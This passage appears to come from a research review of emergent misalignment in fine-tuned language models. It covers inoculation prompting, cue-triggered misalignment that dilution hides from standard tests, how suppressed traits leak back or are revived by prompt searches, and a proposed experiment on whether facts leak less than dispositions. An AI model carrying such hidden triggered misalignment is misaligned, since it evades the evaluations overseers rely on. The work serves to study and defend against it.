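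Li and colleagues also told four models without this fine-tuning to be evil, or showed them eight examples of evil replies in the prompt. These models also gave harmful answers, but how harmful they were had no consistent relation to distance. The fading therefore seems to come from fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona.

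Format also mattered. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code with the same content, the trained models became less misaligned. Such format changes cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Format affects facts similarly, although Jang and colleagues found a sharper effect in a small model, which recalled new capitals almost perfectly after "is" but hardly at all after a colon.

Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question made its evil scores vary by 51 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. Distance from the training data could not predict these changes, but a direction fitted to the model's internal states predicted them moderately well. Recall of the invented capitals also depended mainly on the last few words before the answer.

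Part of the unevenness was there before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal states for each question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation in alignment between questions.

### Harmless until the prompt looks familiar

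Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting harmful training data with harmless data can hide misalignment rather than remove it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. In another, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions with and without a reminder of the harmful data, which was a mention of fishing or the sea for the recipes and an instruction to write the answer as a Python string for the code.

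| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% | 0.31 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chats | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 0.02 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chats | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | below 0.07 |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions | 0 |

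The last column is calculated from the published figures, again with a baseline of zero. The fish figures cover only the three questions the researchers single out. Dilution nearly eliminated leakage but reduced misalignment much less when the cue was present, so a standard test would have missed most of the remaining misalignment.

Fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards worked better. After further fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when questions included the coding cue, about ten times the rate without the cue. Most of these answers were to two of the eight questions.

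The controls from the original experiment were also less free of misalignment than they had seemed. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for educational purposes gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

When the cue was present, the misalignment was still broad. The fish-recipe model gave harmful answers about making money and relieving boredom, subjects its recipes never covered. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches both a general tendency and one tied to features of the training data, and that mixing in harmless data mostly weakens the general one.

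### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting deliberately ties a disposition to a cue. Tan and colleagues rewrote answers to maths questions in Spanish and capital letters, then trained GPT-4.1 on them under the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the prompt, the model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. Training under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code and unpopular tastes.

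The prompt has to describe the trait. A prompt with similar wording that left out the insecure code had no such effect. Tan and colleagues think a good prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model generally. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Wichers and colleagues, sketches a mathematical model of this. In simplified form:

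change in the trait without the prompt = k × (level that training rewards − level that the prompt already produces)

Here k is the share of the change that carries over when the prompt is removed. If the prompt alone produces the rewarded level, the bracket is zero and training changes nothing. The paper offers this only as a rough approximation.

The formula implies that a prompt cannot inoculate against something the model cannot do. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inoculation Adapters* by training a model on French text in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. They wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. The model could not write the cipher when asked beforehand, and asking for it during training did not stop the model from learning it.

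An arbitrary fact is a similar case. No instruction will make a model say that Uriah Hawthorne wrote *Abyssal Melodies* before it has learned this, unless the instruction states the fact. A prompt that states it might well inoculate the model against learning it, since the answer would be easy to predict. The experiments on Gemini 1.5 Flash offer some support, because training on several statements of a fact worked better when each was a separate example. But nobody seems to have tested inoculation against a fact directly.

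Inoculation against a disposition can also use a cue whose meaning the model learned in fine-tuning, but not reliably. Tan and colleagues first trained a small model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish under one of these prompts. "You are Bob" kept the model from learning to speak Spanish generally about as well as a plain instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals.

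### How far the cues leak

Inoculated traits come back when a prompt resembles the training prompt, and the resemblance can be slight. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" then brought back misaligned answers, which they had not done in the original model. With another dataset, even a prompt that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt triggered the trait.

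*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring a trait back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one it had in training. For misalignment, the relation was strongest in layer 16 of a 7B Qwen model and layer 32 of a 14B one. For writing in capital letters, it was strongest near the output. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers chose the layers with the highest correlations.

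The way training answers are produced also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the wrong answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's later answers to unrelated questions under the training prompt were misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6%, and harmless or opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training data cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of misaligned answers from 6.3% to 3.1%.

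Stratified inoculation, the method of *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), is meant to make cues leak less by adding clean examples that do not show the trait. The paper measures leakage with no system prompt and with five kinds of prompt that do not ask for the trait: prompts that are irrelevant, are negated, cover a related subject, share keywords, or have the same structure. In the harmful-advice tests of one version, prompts with the same structure leaked most.

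Riché and colleagues replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights. They trained this adapter on the unwanted trait alone, froze it while a second adapter learned the task, and then deleted the first. This left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than a prompt did, and it kept the model from reliably learning the cipher. On average over nine tests, it also suppressed the wanted trait more than a prompt did, though the uncertainty was large.

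Another option is a cue that users cannot type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained it to stand for the unwanted trait. They used the token as the whole system prompt during fine-tuning, then removed it. After stratified inoculation, typing the original English instruction made 12–32% of answers misaligned in the tests that could show a difference. After inoculation with the new token, the figure was at most 8%.

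The new token hid the trait without deleting it. With access to the weights, the researchers could search automatically for a system prompt that revived the trait. On a Gemma model, this search worked nearly as well as it did after stratified inoculation. It worked about half as well on an OLMo model and failed on a Qwen model. Training with the new token also failed to suppress sycophancy and harassment.

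### What happens to facts behind a cue

The closest evidence on facts comes from work on implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues put a tag, a kind of cue, on their documents, and the model still acted on the claims in tests without the tag.

Warnings that the documents were false did not confine plausible claims either, but a system prompt telling the model to pretend did confine them. This resembles inoculation. An instruction to pretend already accounts for false answers, so training on them changes the model less, but a warning that a textbook is false doesn't make its next sentence easier to predict. The comparison is imperfect because the pretence experiment used chats, while the warnings came with documents.

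Jang and colleagues found a more precise link between a fact and the context of its training in the model's internal state just before the answer, which they call the context state. When the model could not recall a capital from a list-style prompt, copying in the state from a normal sentence about the same country raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. They then shifted this state during training towards the one produced by a different kind of request, without changing the training sentences. With no shift at test time, the model completed "The capital of X:" 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% after normal training.

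Adding an unrelated thirty-token passage before the request did not change which prompts worked. A system prompt also comes before the request, so recall of a fact might not depend on a cue placed there, even if it depends on how the question is worded. But the model had not seen the passage in training, and it might learn to use a cue that appeared throughout training.

One experiment, run for a different purpose, measured something like a fact and a disposition behind the same cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the 90 harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The training questions all asked for the same unusual answer format, and the tests kept this format. They excluded one of ten runs, in which the inoculation failed.

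| Measure | No system prompt | Training prompt | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its name as Hitler | at most 1% in seven runs | nearly 100% | about 0.01 or less in those runs |
| Gives misaligned answers to general questions | 6% | 13% | about 0.46 |

By this measure, the name leaked far less than the misalignment. But this is weak evidence that facts leak less than dispositions, because the model had to infer the name, which the training data never stated, and Hitler is among the best-known people in history. The prompt also asks for a character, which matters more for a question about the model's name than for most other questions. With a different inoculation prompt, the name came back only under prompts very close to the original.

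O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained two kinds of disposition behind one cue. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, in which AI systems may misbehave. They then fine-tuned it in this mode on risky advice written in a particular style, such as German or Shakespearean prose.

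Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompt but not the documents. Misalignment on other subjects was also lower, at 17% compared with 41%. The writing styles still carried over, so the cue reduced the conduct that the documents had linked to it but not other conduct. Similar prompts could bring back the misalignment, and the results did not hold reliably for models of 30 and 550 billion parameters.

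What a cue leads the model to expect can evidently matter as much as the kind of thing trained behind it. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment included no facts, so it cannot show whether facts would have stayed behind the same cue.

### Why the comparison is uneven

A fact's subject acts as a cue, because the fact can appear only in answers to questions about that subject. The fact's absence from other conversations is therefore not evidence that it failed to spread.

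The subject's name may also make an added cue unnecessary. Suppose every training sentence about Hawthorne follows a tag, and no sentence without the tag mentions him. His name alone is then enough to predict the title, so using the tag would barely improve the model's predictions. But if half the training data shows reckless answers after a tag and the other half shows careful answers without it, the tag may be the model's only way to predict which kind of answer to give. This difference could explain why implanted beliefs leaked past their tag, and it suggests that facts might leak more than dispositions in a fair test.

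Scoring widens the gap further, because exact match accepts only one particular name, while any kind of harm counts as misalignment. If researchers scored facts as loosely as misalignment, some failures would count as spread. For example, Llama 2 named another invented celebrity when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, and a model trained on a text about joy and vermilion began to mention vermilion in answers about sand. Scoring dispositions as strictly as facts would mean counting a misaligned answer only if it contained a particular piece of harmful advice from the training data.

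The two kinds of training also differ in how much they ask a model to learn. Suppose the model already knows thirty names and thirty descriptions and has to learn which name goes with which description. There are 30! possible pairings, about 2.65 × 10³². Picking out one of them takes

log₂(30!) ≈ 108 bits

where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Switching on a disposition that the model already has, such as recklessness, takes about one bit. Even choosing which of a thousand known dispositions to switch on takes only about ten.

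Experiments nevertheless use more data for the disposition. Each one-way set of celebrity facts has 900 documents, or about eight per bit. To train insecure code behind a trigger, Tan and colleagues used 6,000 insecure examples with the trigger and 6,000 secure ones without it, which together teach a single choice. The model can also learn that choice from any of the examples, whereas a document about one celebrity contains no direct information about the other twenty-nine.

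These numbers only illustrate how much the data has to specify. They don't measure what happens in a model's weights or how hard the task is for the model. The cipher used by Riché and colleagues has a short rule, but the quality of the decoded French was close to 0 after 5,000 examples and only a little above 0.20 after 50,000. Behavior that a model cannot already produce may therefore be as hard to learn as a list of arbitrary facts.

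### A matched test

A fair comparison would vary whether the model learns facts or conduct separately from whether the content is arbitrary or systematic. The four conditions below use thirty cities the model already knows and thirty ways of replying it has already mastered, such as in German, in verse or with reckless advice.

| | Arbitrary | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Each of thirty invented people lives in a different city, chosen at random | All thirty people live in the same city |
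| Conduct | For each of thirty topics, the model replies in a different way, chosen at random | The model replies in the same way on all thirty topics |

The two arbitrary conditions each take 108 bits to specify, and the two systematic ones each take about five, enough to choose one option out of thirty. The conduct conditions use topics where the fact conditions use people, so both kinds of content have a subject.

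All four conditions should use the same short system prompt as the cue, the same number of examples and the same variety of wording. Half of the examples should leave out the cue and show a neutral reply about the same subjects, such as "I don't know where she lives" or an answer in plain English, because otherwise the model could ignore the cue. Repeating the experiment without these neutral examples would show whether facts leak more when their subject is enough to identify them.

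Training should continue until the models do equally well with the cue in all four conditions. The researchers would then ask new questions about the same subjects with the cue, without it, and with the kinds of prompt used in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They would score the probability the model gives to the correct city or way of replying, compared with the other twenty-nine, and calculate leakage relative to the model before training. The systematic conditions should also include new people and topics, to test whether the model has learned a rule.

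| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Facts leak less than conduct, whether arbitrary or systematic | Facts are more tied to their training context |
| Arbitrary content leaks less than systematic content, for facts and conduct alike | The usual comparison mistakes arbitrariness for a property of facts |
| Only arbitrary facts leak less | Random links between names are a special problem, as the reversal curse might suggest |
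| All four conditions leak equally | Differences in training data and scoring probably explain the published gap |
| Facts leak more than conduct | The subject's name works as a cue and makes the added one less important |

Any of these results could depend on the model and on chance. Dubiński and colleagues tested the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" on inoculated models that differed only in random seed. Some never called themselves Hitler, and others did so 90% of the time. The test would need many runs in each condition and more than one size of model. It should also use a second cue whose meaning fits the trained content, since O'Brien and colleagues found that their tag reduced misalignment only after the model had been given documents explaining it.
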